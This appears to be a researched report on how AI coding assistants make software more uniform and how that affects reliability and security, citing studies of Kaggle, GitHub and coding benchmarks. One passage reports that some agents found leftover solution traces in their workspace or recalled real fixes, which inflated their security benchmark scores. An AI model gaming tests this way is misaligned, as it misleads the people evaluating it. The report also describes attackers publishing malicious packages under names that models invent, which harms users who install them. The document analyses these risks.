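Average distance can also hide a lack of variety. If 20 programs form two tight groups that are far apart, their average distance is substantial even though they contain only two kinds of solution. Effective rank addresses this by estimating the number of independent directions in which the programs vary. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total variation along each direction, then

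effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Variation spread evenly over four directions gives an effective rank of 4. If 90% of the variation lies along one direction and 10% along another, the effective rank is about 1.4.

### Names in research code

*code_transformed* tracked names in 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post research. The repositories contained about a million files and dated from early 2020 to the third quarter of 2025. In Python, the share of function names in snake_case, meaning lowercase words joined by underscores, rose from 40.7% in the first quarter of 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Function names also became longer. Language models tested on contest problems also used snake_case and long function names more than human contestants did.

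The match is suggestive, but some of the trends began before assistants were common. The mix of projects in the sample also changed, with computer science making up 73% of the Python repositories in early 2023, 62% in early 2025 and 83% two quarters later. This can't explain the whole rise in snake_case, which became more common in computer science and in other fields. Other measures didn't move toward the models' style. Variable names in C and C++ became shorter, although the models tended to use longer ones, and neither the complexity of the code nor its share of comments showed a clear trend.

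The study counted one-word names such as `load` separately from snake_case names such as `load_data`, though both follow PEP 8. Some of the increase in snake_case may therefore come from programmers writing more descriptive names rather than abandoning a competing convention. The study also didn't measure how similar the repositories were to each other.

*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) compares repositories created in the same month, September 2025, which avoids the problem of older trends. Repositories with signs of language-model use in their history used longer names. They also more often used the naming format already common in their language, rather than shifting towards one format across all languages. One would expect this if models learn each language's conventions separately. However, teams that use AI may differ from other teams in ways that also affect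 naming.

### The seed value 42

Machine-learning programs often use random numbers, for example to split data into training and test sets. Programmers set a seed, the random generator's starting number, so that they can repeat a run exactly. Seeds can affect how well a model trains, but programmers usually treat the choice as arbitrary. Many use 42 almost purely by convention. The number is the answer to the ultimate question of life in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

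Burtch measured the spread of 42 as a random seed on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests and lets contestants publish their code. The main dataset contains 61,565 Python submissions to 285 contests, from 2019 to mid-2026. About 41% of the submissions set a seed. By May 2026, 91.9% of those with a seed used 42 at least once.

To estimate the trend, the study fitted a line that can change slope when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022:

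share = 42.364 + 0.315 · t + 0.165 · post + 0.918 · t · post

Here t is the number of months since the release, and post is 0 before the release and 1 after it. In this equation, 0.918 is the change in the slope, so the monthly increase went from 0.315 percentage points before the release to 0.315 + 0.918, or about 1.23 points, after it, which is nearly four times the earlier rate. Burtch instead writes that the monthly increase roughly tripled, from 0.31 to 0.92 points.

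The observed share supports the larger figure. The share was about 42.5% at the release, so an increase of 1.23 points a month would bring it to about 94% after 42 months, close to the actual 91.9%. An increase of 0.92 points a month would bring it to only 81%.

The seed 42 also spread outside Kaggle. In a sample of almost 20,000 machine-learning repositories on GitHub, it appeared in more than 70% of the files from early 2026 that set a seed. These dates are less precise than Kaggle's because the study dated each file by when its repository was created.

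Programmers already chose one seed value more than 40% of the time, from an enormous number of possibilities. Low-temperature sampling and typicality bias would magnify a habit like this. The choice of seed doesn't show whether contestants also began to solve problems in the same way.

### Text and approach in Kaggle contests

To find out, Burtch compared submissions within each contest, where everyone works on the same problem. The analysis used each contestant's last submission before the deadline and left out explicit copies of other people's code. It excluded comments and replaced every seed with a placeholder, so neither could account for the result. Average distances came from 252 contests with at least 20 contestants, and effective ranks from 205 contests with at least 50.

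The average TF-IDF distance was flat before ChatGPT's release. It then fell by 0.0017 a month from about 0.79, a total drop of about 0.07 over three and a half years. The effective rank of the text fell from about 33 to 28. Neither measure changed significantly for the embeddings.

The evidence that text and approach behaved differently is stronger for effective rank than for distance. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the embedding-distance trend runs from −0.0021 to +0.0006 a month, so it includes a fall as fast as the one in the text. For effective rank, the intervals for the change in trend don't overlap, running from −0.239 to −0.081 a month for the text and from −0.019 to +0.106 for the embeddings. Measurements with a second embedding model also showed no significant change in approach.

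#### Which parts of the code converged

The text of submissions became more similar in some places than in others. The table shows the monthly trend in TF-IDF distance after ChatGPT's release, where negative numbers mean that submissions became more similar. Keyword arguments are inputs that the programmer labels, such as `sep` in `read_csv(path, sep=";")`.

| Part of the code | Change in distance per month |
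|---|---|
| Library names | −0.0031 |
| Variable names | −0.0030 |
| Function calls | −0.0026 |
| Names of keyword arguments | −0.0024 |
| Numeric values | −0.0002 |
| Text values | +0.0002 |

The last two trends are indistinguishable from zero. Function calls that load, rearrange or plot data converged, but those that name a machine-learning algorithm, architecture or optimiser did not. The convergence in library names is consistent with coding assistants favouring certain tools.

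Contest submissions that were already conventional converged most. The most unusual ones stayed about as unusual as before.

#### Experienced contestants

Newcomers who rely heavily on AI could have made the average submission more conventional even if nobody else changed. Burtch therefore separately analyzed contestants who had published at least one submission before ChatGPT, comparing each person's distance from other contestants over time. By the first half of 2026, their TF-IDF distance had fallen by 0.032 and their embedding distance by a negligible 0.002.

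So experienced contestants also changed how they wrote code. TF-IDF distance fell by 0.07 in the full sample and by less than half that among experienced contestants, so newcomers may also have contributed, although the two estimates use different comparison periods.

#### Comments as a sign of AI use

To link the trend to AI more directly, the study trained a classifier to recognise comments written by language models. The human examples came from submissions published before ChatGPT, and the model examples came from solutions that four models wrote for the same contests. The share of submissions with comments that looked model-written rose from about 1% to about 17% by mid-2026. This probably understates AI use because people can delete or rewrite the comments.

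The same contestant was more likely to use 42 in submissions whose comments looked model-written. After also accounting for differences between contests, the probability was 12.5 percentage points higher at the highest classifier score than at the lowest. Controlling for the month as well reduced the difference to 10.2 points, so the general rise of 42 over time doesn't explain most of the link.

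Contests with more AI use also had more similar submissions. Where the share of apparently AI-assisted submissions was 10 percentage points higher, the average TF-IDF distance was 0.017 lower and the embedding distance was 0.009 lower. Both differences were statistically significant, but the effective rank of the embeddings did not differ significantly. This suggests that AI use may slightly narrow the range of approaches, although the trend over time shows no narrowing. Contests with more AI use may also differ in ways that the study's controls missed.

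### Fifty long-lived projects

*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 Java and 25 Python projects that began before 2021 and later showed traces of coding agents. It compared the functions in each project's 2021 version with those added from 2021 to 2024 and those added from 2024 to 2026, using embeddings from two models and a score for the literal text and syntax.

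The measurements showed no consistent rise in similarity. In Java, functions added by 2024 and by 2026 were significantly less alike than those in the 2021 versions, by about 0.05 on one embedding measure and 0.04 on the text measure. The other embedding measure showed no significant change. In Python, no difference was significant on any measure.

The Java result may come partly from the method. The 2021 versions contained about a million functions that the projects had accumulated over many years, while the later groups contained only about 100,000 and 90,000 new ones. The team compared each function with the 20 most similar functions in the same project and group. A function is likely to have closer matches in a larger group, so similarity could appear to fall even if programmers wrote code as before.

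The 2024 and 2026 groups were close in size, which makes them easier to compare. Similarity didn't change significantly between them in either language. This comparison is better evidence against a large effect from the arrival of agents, though 25 projects per language may be too few to detect a smaller one.

The measurements also compare code only within each project. Suppose two companies ask the same assistant to build an online shop. Within each shop, the functions for payments, search and delivery may differ greatly, while the two shops' payment functions are almost identical. The measurements would show low similarity within each project but would not detect the similarity between projects. A fall in similarity within projects may simply mean that they contain less repeated code.

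Marchezan and colleagues also looked at code quality. The number of code smells per function, meaning patterns that an analyser flags as hard to maintain, was 7% lower in 2026 than in 2021. Complexity didn't change significantly. As with similarity, the comparison can't show whether AI was responsible.

### AI-written and human code in the same repository

Another approach is to find code that programmers have credited to AI. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each comment referred to. They then looked for human code of about the same length, in the same language and repository, from before the repository's first known use of AI. They found matches for 36,855 functions and other parts of files, and for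 7,471 whole files.

The two kinds of code were very similar in structure. Many of the differences in length, nesting, control flow and similar properties were small but statistically significant because the sample was so large. Experiments in which models solve isolated tasks had found larger differences. Mao and colleagues suggest that developers review and revise the models' code until it fits the project. The models may also do some of this fitting themselves, since agents almost always follow the conventions of the existing code they read.

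AI-written files had a higher proportion of comments. That fits the assistants' reputation, but the team found these files by searching for comments, which could exaggerate the difference.

The difference in duplication was larger. About 13% of the AI-written code matched code in another file, compared with 27% of the human code. This is consistent with the lower similarity in the Java projects, because a program with fewer copied passages should also have fewer closely matching functions. But duplicate detectors look for matching text, so they may miss cases where a model writes a new version of a function that already exists elsewhere in the project.

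### Why the studies disagree

The Kaggle results are compatible with those from the 50 projects. In a contest, everyone starts with the same data and goal, so a shared habit stands out. In established projects, the subject matter and existing conventions account for much of how the code looks. An assistant that follows each project's conventions could make every project more consistent without reducing the differences between projects.

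The studies also looked at different levels of a program, from naming to libraries to overall approach. Naming changed in the research code and converged on Kaggle, but there is only weak evidence that approaches converged. The evidence on libraries is mixed. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) followed individual Python programmers on GitHub as their use of AI changed. They estimate that having AI write 30% of a programmer's functions is associated with using 2.2% more new libraries and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries.

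Programmers can each use a wider range of libraries while becoming more alike as a group. If a data analyst and a web developer each learn the other's usual library, both have broadened their range, but they now have more libraries in common. Daniotti and colleagues argue that AI also encourages combinations of libraries that nobody had used before, so programmers picking up each other's libraries can't account for everything they found. Their data ends in 2024, before most of the growth in agents.

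None of these studies assigned AI tools at random. A before-and-after comparison also picks up the effects of everything else that changed after November 2022, such as the spread of formatters, new versions of libraries or a popular tutorial. All 50 long-lived projects eventually used agents, so there was no comparison group. The analysis of AI-written comments on Kaggle is better evidence than a time trend, but people still chose when to use AI. A stronger test would give assistants to a random half of the contestants in several contests and compare the variety of solutions in the two groups.

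### Converging on what people delegate

Burtch attributes the Kaggle results to what contestants ask for. A contestant may tell the assistant which algorithm to use without mentioning the seed, the variable names or how to load the data. On this account, code stays diverse in the choices people make themselves and converges on the model's defaults in the rest.

The results for different parts of the code fit this explanation. Variable names and data-loading functions converged, while calls to machine-learning algorithms did not. The study didn't include the contestants' prompts, so which choices they delegated is unknown. Competition could also explain the pattern, because contestants can win by changing the model's choice of algorithm but not by changing its variable names. Prompts could help to separate these explanations, since if delegation is the cause, algorithms should converge among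 contestants who didn't specify one.

A simple model shows why convergence in approach might be hard to see at first. Suppose a problem has five good approaches and people who choose for themselves pick each one equally often. An assistant picks its favourite 80% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If at least one of two programmers chooses personally, the chance that they use the same approach is 20%. If both leave the choice to the assistant, it is 0.8² + 4 · 0.05², or 65%. When a share d of programmers delegate the choice, the chance for a random pair is therefore

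0.20 · (1 − d²) + 0.65 · d²

| Programmers who delegate the approach | Chance that two use the same one |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 100% | 65% |

The chance rises only if both programmers delegate, so the effect is tiny while delegation is rare and grows quickly once it is common. The lack of a clear trend in approaches up to mid-2026 would therefore be weak evidence about a time when most people delegate the choice of approach.

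Agents are likely to lead people to delegate the choice of method more often. A user who asks an agent to fix a bug often doesn't care how it does so, and Burtch expects approaches to converge more in such cases. He also expects more convergence in routine work, where nobody gains by being different, than in contests. Some people may delegate the choice because they believe the model knows better.

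Delegating choices to assistants leads to convergence only if the assistants share strong defaults. They do for some choices, such as the service that runs a project's tests, but not for others. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) compared the external packages that different agents declared for the same programming tasks. Averaged over four languages, two agents had no packages in common 53.3% of the time. Claude Code attempted each task three times and never declared exactly the same set in all three attempts, though a single different package is enough to break an exact match.

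The delegation explanation therefore also depends on the agents' defaults. As agents take over more decisions, software should become more alike where those defaults are strong and shared, and less so where they vary from run to run or depend on the project. In new projects, architectures as well as names could become more similar. In established projects, the existing code will probably limit the effect.

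Similar approaches could do harm even if each program is good by itself. Kaggle ranks contestants on a public leaderboard during a contest, then scores them on hidden data at the end. Across 129 contests, Burtch found that scores fell further on the hidden data when the published submissions were more alike. Severe drops were about twice as common in the most uniform contests, although the typical uniform contest did no worse than the typical diverse one. Similarity of approach predicted the average drop slightly better than similarity of text, but Burtch couldn't separate the two. The result suggests that people who solve a problem in the same way are more likely to fail together. It doesn't show that AI made the drops worse, because most of the variation was between contests rather than over time.

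## Effects on reliability and security, 2025–2026

Burtch's contest data suggest that similar programs tend to fail together. Within a single program, though, conventions often make faults easier to find. A reviewer who knows the usual way to query a database can skim queries written that way and spend more time on the rest of the code. Conventions also help security scanners, which look for known patterns and recognise a popular library more easily than a home-made substitute.

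Some coding conventions protect against attacks. If a program builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a user typed, an attacker can type a command and the database will run it. The standard defence, a parameterised query, sends the user's text separately, so the database treats it only as data. A model that always writes parameterised queries prevents this attack even if the request doesn't mention security.

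### Model code and Stack Overflow answers

In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, Rashidi (2026) compared code from nine open-weight models with code that people had posted on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The 31 tasks included storing passwords, checking login tokens and accepting uploaded files. The models wrote 411 samples in response to ordinary requests. Each of the 117 human samples was the largest block of code in an answer that users had scored positively.

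| | Stack Overflow | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in characters | 552 | 1,801 |
| Samples with error handling | 8% | 31% |
| Mean security score | 0.12 | 0.40 |

The security score is the share of a task's listed secure patterns that appear in the code, minus the share of its listed insecure patterns that appear. If a task lists four secure and two insecure patterns, a sample with three secure patterns and one insecure pattern scores 0.75 − 0.5, or 0.25. The patterns are text searches, so they don't show whether the code uses a defence correctly. A program that calls a strong password-hashing function and then stores the original password still gets credit for the call.

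The human baseline is also weak. Many popular answers are old, and answers to narrow questions cover only what was asked. A program three times as long has more room for secure patterns. For some tasks, such as storing passwords in Go, the search found no human answers, so the two averages cover different mixes of tasks. The comparison suggests that the models' code is safer than what a programmer might have copied from the site, but it didn't include careful programmers writing complete programs.

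The average does not show that the models were safer than people on some patterns and less safe on others. Every model sample that stored passwords used a strong hashing method, compared with 17% of the human samples. The models used parameterised queries in 88% of the relevant samples, and people did in 50%. But the models put a secret, such as a password for an outside service, directly into the code in 36% of the samples checked for this, and the human answers never did. Models often write a placeholder there to make the program complete, and a programmer may forget to replace it. When the task was to run a system command with user input, 5 of 12 model samples and 1 of 7 human samples could let an attacker add commands.

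Rashidi also writes that people let any website call a service more often than models do, but the paper's own figures are 25% for people and 32% for models. The broader pattern is more convincing. The models did best where the safe choice was a well-known library function, so convention helps with security when the usual method is also safe. They lost their lead where the program had to guard against a threat that the request didn't mention.

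The error-handling figure needs similar care because it counts all handlers equally, whether they report a bad port number or silently replace it.

In a separate test, Rashidi gave models short programs that each had a known vulnerability and asked for a fix. Of 131 repairs, 77% removed the insecure pattern and added the right defence. Another 16% only removed the insecure pattern. For example, a model might delete a weak hashing function and leave the program storing passwords as plain text. A scanner that searches only for the weak function would report no problem.

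### Doubled output at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers in their ordinary work at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise.

A constant revert rate is good evidence against a sharp drop in quality, but when the number of changes doubles, so does the number of reverts. The revert rate also excludes faults that nobody notices and faults that developers fix with another change.

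Reviewers may also be looking less closely. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) studied 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after coding agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so agents are probably not the cause. Testing improved slightly where developers had adopted agents. Still, reviewers who spend less time on a change rely more on whether the code looks careful.

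### How a silent fallback hides a fault

Code can look careful and still be dangerous. This function loads a list of users whom a website has banned:

```python
def load_banned_users(path):
    """Return the names of users who may not log in."""
    try:
        with open(path) as file:
            return set(file.read().split())
    except Exception:
        return set()
```

The function has a clear name and a description, closes the file properly, and handles errors. But if somebody moves the file, the function returns an empty set and every banned user can log in. As with the silent fallback to port 8080, no error appears, so a monitoring system that watches for crashes reports nothing. Without the `try` and `except`, the login page would stop working and somebody would soon find the cause.

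The main difference is how long the fault lasts. Suppose 1,000 people try to log in each hour, and ten of them are banned. If the login page crashes and an engineer repairs it in half an hour, about 500 people can't log in. If the fallback hides the fault for 30 days, the site admits banned users about 7,200 times.

The crash is better when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer. If a shop's list of recommended products fails to load, an empty list is much better than a broken shop. Even then, the program should record the error and alert somebody, so that the fallback doesn't become permanent. If a list of banned users fails to load, refusing all logins is probably safer than accepting them all.

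Training on tests may favour such fallbacks, but no published study appears to have counted how often they cause failures in working software. There is better evidence that agents' code deteriorates as they extend it and that working code is often insecure.

### Agents extending their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents repeatedly extend programs they wrote themselves, whereas most coding benchmarks give an agent a complete specification and test the result once. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 steps called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, and later checkpoints add more programming languages, more flexible searches and automatic corrections.

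At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new specification and its own earlier code, but not the tests or the previous conversation. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the code's structure and has to build on it at later checkpoints.

None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This measure is strict because tests from earlier checkpoints still apply, so one early mistake can make a model fail every later checkpoint. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when only the current checkpoint's tests were counted. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard also ranks GPT 5.5 first, with 14.29%, or one checkpoint fewer.

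The programs also did worse as a problem went on. The pass rate on tests of failure cases, such as invalid input, fell from 80.1% at the start of a problem to 62.2% at the end. It fell from 64.6% to 35.5% on tests of the functions described in the specification, but only from 62.7% to 57.7% on the more exhaustive hidden tests. Later checkpoints may be harder, so poor structure may not explain the whole decline.

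#### Erosion and verbosity

To measure structure, the team used cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every branch. They gave each function a mass:

mass = complexity · √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10. A function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten smaller functions, each with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines. The large function has a mass of 200, and the smaller ones have a mass of 12 each, or 120 together. The program's erosion is 200/320, or about 63%. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of unnecessary code.

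| | Agents' programs | 473 human Python projects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. The model handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches and did not create a helper function. A reviewer might accept any one of those pairs, but anyone who later changes how the program reads options must edit all seven.

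The comparison with human projects probably exaggerates the difference. The team based some of its verbosity patterns on code that agents had written, so the measure is likely to detect agents' bad habits better than people's. Erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code as in the median human project, but each agent step was a whole new feature, while each human step was one of up to 30 randomly sampled changes. Erosion and verbosity make software harder to change, but that does not necessarily make it fail.

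Telling the agents to avoid verbose and over-engineered code lowered GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT 5.3 Codex also wrote better-structured code with this instruction and passed as many checkpoints as without it. In most cases, the code still deteriorated as the agents extended it.

Kadam ran the benchmark on thirteen models current in October 2026 and found that the more capable models, which completed more long programming tasks, had lower erosion (correlation −0.97). But a newer version of a model can have higher erosion. Orlanski and colleagues measured an average of 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.76 for Opus 4.7.

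### Working but insecure features

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested security in existing projects. Vibe coding means describing a program to an agent in ordinary language and accepting the result with little review. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects and covers 79 types of security weakness.

Each task starts from a real vulnerability that a project's developers had fixed. The team went back to the version before the fix, removed the vulnerable feature, and had an agent write a request for the feature that didn't mention the security problem. The project's existing tests check whether a new implementation works, and the tests that came with the fix check whether it is secure. The team confirmed that the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and that the fixed code passed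 both. They also rewrote security tests that would have rejected other secure solutions.

They ran four models in three agent programs. Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent produced the highest share of working solutions, although the other three models produced more of them in another program, OpenHands. These are the results for SWE-agent:

| Model | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% |
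| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% |

About four in five of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions were therefore insecure. The benchmark shows that working solutions are often insecure on tasks where a human developer has already taken a natural approach and written insecure code. It doesn't show that agents write less secure code than people, because the original human code for every task would score zero for security.

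In one task from the web framework Django, the agent had to write the function that checks a password. Its version returned immediately if an account had no usable password. Returning early is a common and often recommended way to handle invalid input, but here it made the reply measurably faster than the reply for a nonexistent username, so an attacker could find out which usernames were real. The secure version runs a fake check that takes the same amount of time. A reviewer who didn't know about this attack might think the fake check was a mistake and remove it.

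Telling the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised Claude 4 Sonnet's share of working and secure solutions only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, 14.5% of solutions were working and secure, but the share that worked, whether secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. Some solutions became secure, while others that had been secure stopped working.

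More capable models also write secure solutions more often, but their security scores remain far below their functional scores. Kadam found that the frontier models of October 2026 had pass rates 38 to 44 percentage points lower on security tests than on functional tests. Scores on this benchmark can be too high because, as Compagna (2026) reports for the security company Endor Labs in *Recall Not Reasoning*, some agents found traces of the solution in their workspace or recalled the project's real fix. After the company corrected for this, security scores were still far below functional scores.

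### Failing on the same inputs

Some systems run two programs side by side so that one can catch the other's errors. This works well only if the programs fail on different inputs. Suppose each fails on a share p of inputs, and their failures have a correlation of ρ. The correlation is zero if the failures are independent and one if the programs always fail together. The share of inputs on which both fail is

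p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

With p at 1%, this gives:

| Correlation | Inputs on which both programs fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% |
| 1 | 1% |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore makes a joint failure about fifty times as likely as independence does, although neither program has become any worse.

Independently written programs can have correlated failures because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of them and on no others. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. Two programs both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.5% of all inputs, so the correlation between their failures is about 0.5.

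Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a system that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran each program on a million test inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

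Several of the programmers had made the same mistake without copying from each other. They compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers.

#### Shared errors between language models

Language models also make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, 160 of which no model answered correctly. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong answers, the most popular one would have received about 23% of the choices. Its actual share was at least 23% on every one of these questions and 100% on some.

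*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar agreement in larger collections of models. Some of it arose because one model was built from another. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors. This weakens the case for having one model check another's code, since better models may be more likely to miss the same mistakes.

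Both studies used tasks other than programming, and the evidence on code is more mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that Kimi K2 was better at avoiding cryptographic weaknesses and Gemini 3 Pro was better at access control. In Endor Labs' *Agent Security League*, which also uses SusVibes, there were 22 tasks that only one combination of agent and model solved securely, but only four for which just one combination passed the functional tests.

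These results suggest that models have different strengths in security. However, when secure solutions are rare, more tasks will have just one secure solution by chance, and Endor Labs also found that scores vary from run to run. Even if the differences are real, they may not help much while failures are so common. If two models each write insecure code for 80% of the tasks, both must do so for at least 60% of all tasks.

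### Invented package names

Models sometimes import a package that doesn't exist, often with a name that follows the usual conventions. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples with 16 models. About 20% of the packages in the samples did not exist. The rate was roughly 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones.

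A name that appears only once is of little use to an attacker, so the team took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%.

Anyone can register an unused name in the public registries from which programmers install packages. An attacker could look for package names that a model often invents and publish malicious code under them. Before the attacker does this, a programmer who follows the model's suggestion gets an error showing that the package doesn't exist. Once the package is published, the installation succeeds, so the model's code looks correct even though the package is malicious.

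In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024), Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security tested whether people would install a package whose name a model had made up. He published an empty package called `huggingface-cli`, a name that models often suggested, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The name is easy to believe because a real tool is called `huggingface-cli`, but the package that contains the tool has a different name.

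These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer agents can search a package registry before they install anything, so they probably invent fewer names. But finding a name there doesn't show that the package is safe. An agent also needs to check who published it and whether it does what the program needs.

### Many systems with one fault

Real packages can spread a fault too. Suppose 1,000 companies each need a login component, and every available component has a 1% chance of a serious fault this year. The expected number of companies with a fault is 1,000 · 0.01, or 10, whichever components they choose. But if they all choose the same component, a fault in it affects all of them at once.

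| How the companies choose | Expected failures | Chance that none fail | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has its own component | 10 | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| Ten components with 100 users each | 10 | 90% | practically 0 |
| One component for everyone | 10 | 99% | 1% |

When companies use separate components, about ten of them have a problem in a typical year. If they all share one component, no company has a problem in most years, but in one year out of a hundred every company fails. A study that counts faults per program would find no difference between these cases unless it covered the bad year.

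If the total harm is the number of companies affected times the harm to each, failing together is as bad on average as failing separately. Failing together is worse when the companies depend on each other. For example, a hospital whose records system is down can send patients to the next hospital only if that hospital's system still works. There may also be too few specialists to repair a thousand systems in one day.

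### Fixing a shared component once

The usual reply is that a fault in a shared component needs only one repair. If 1,000 companies write their own login components, each has to find and fix its own faults, and many lack the expertise. A popular component has more users to notice faults and often has specialists to maintain it. If sharing reduces the chance of a serious fault from 1% to 0.2%, the expected number of failures falls from 10 to 2, but a fault in the shared component would affect all 1,000 companies at once.

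This benefit depends on maintainers learning of the fault before an attacker exploits it widely, and on users installing the fixed version. The agents that Twist and Zhang studied usually specified a version for the dependencies they added, and an exact version number can keep a fault in place until somebody updates the number.

The reply also doesn't apply to code that models write from scratch for each project. If an agent writes the same flawed password check for 1,000 companies, their systems share a weakness but have no shared component to update. Each company has to find its own copy, which may have different names and a different layout from the others. Claude Code's growing tendency to write its own components could reduce dependence on popular packages without reducing shared faults. The risk is smaller if the components differ in their faults as well as their wording.

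Central updates can deliver a fault to everyone as quickly as a repair. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Installing updates on a small share of machines first limits this danger but leaves the others exposed to the old fault for a little longer.
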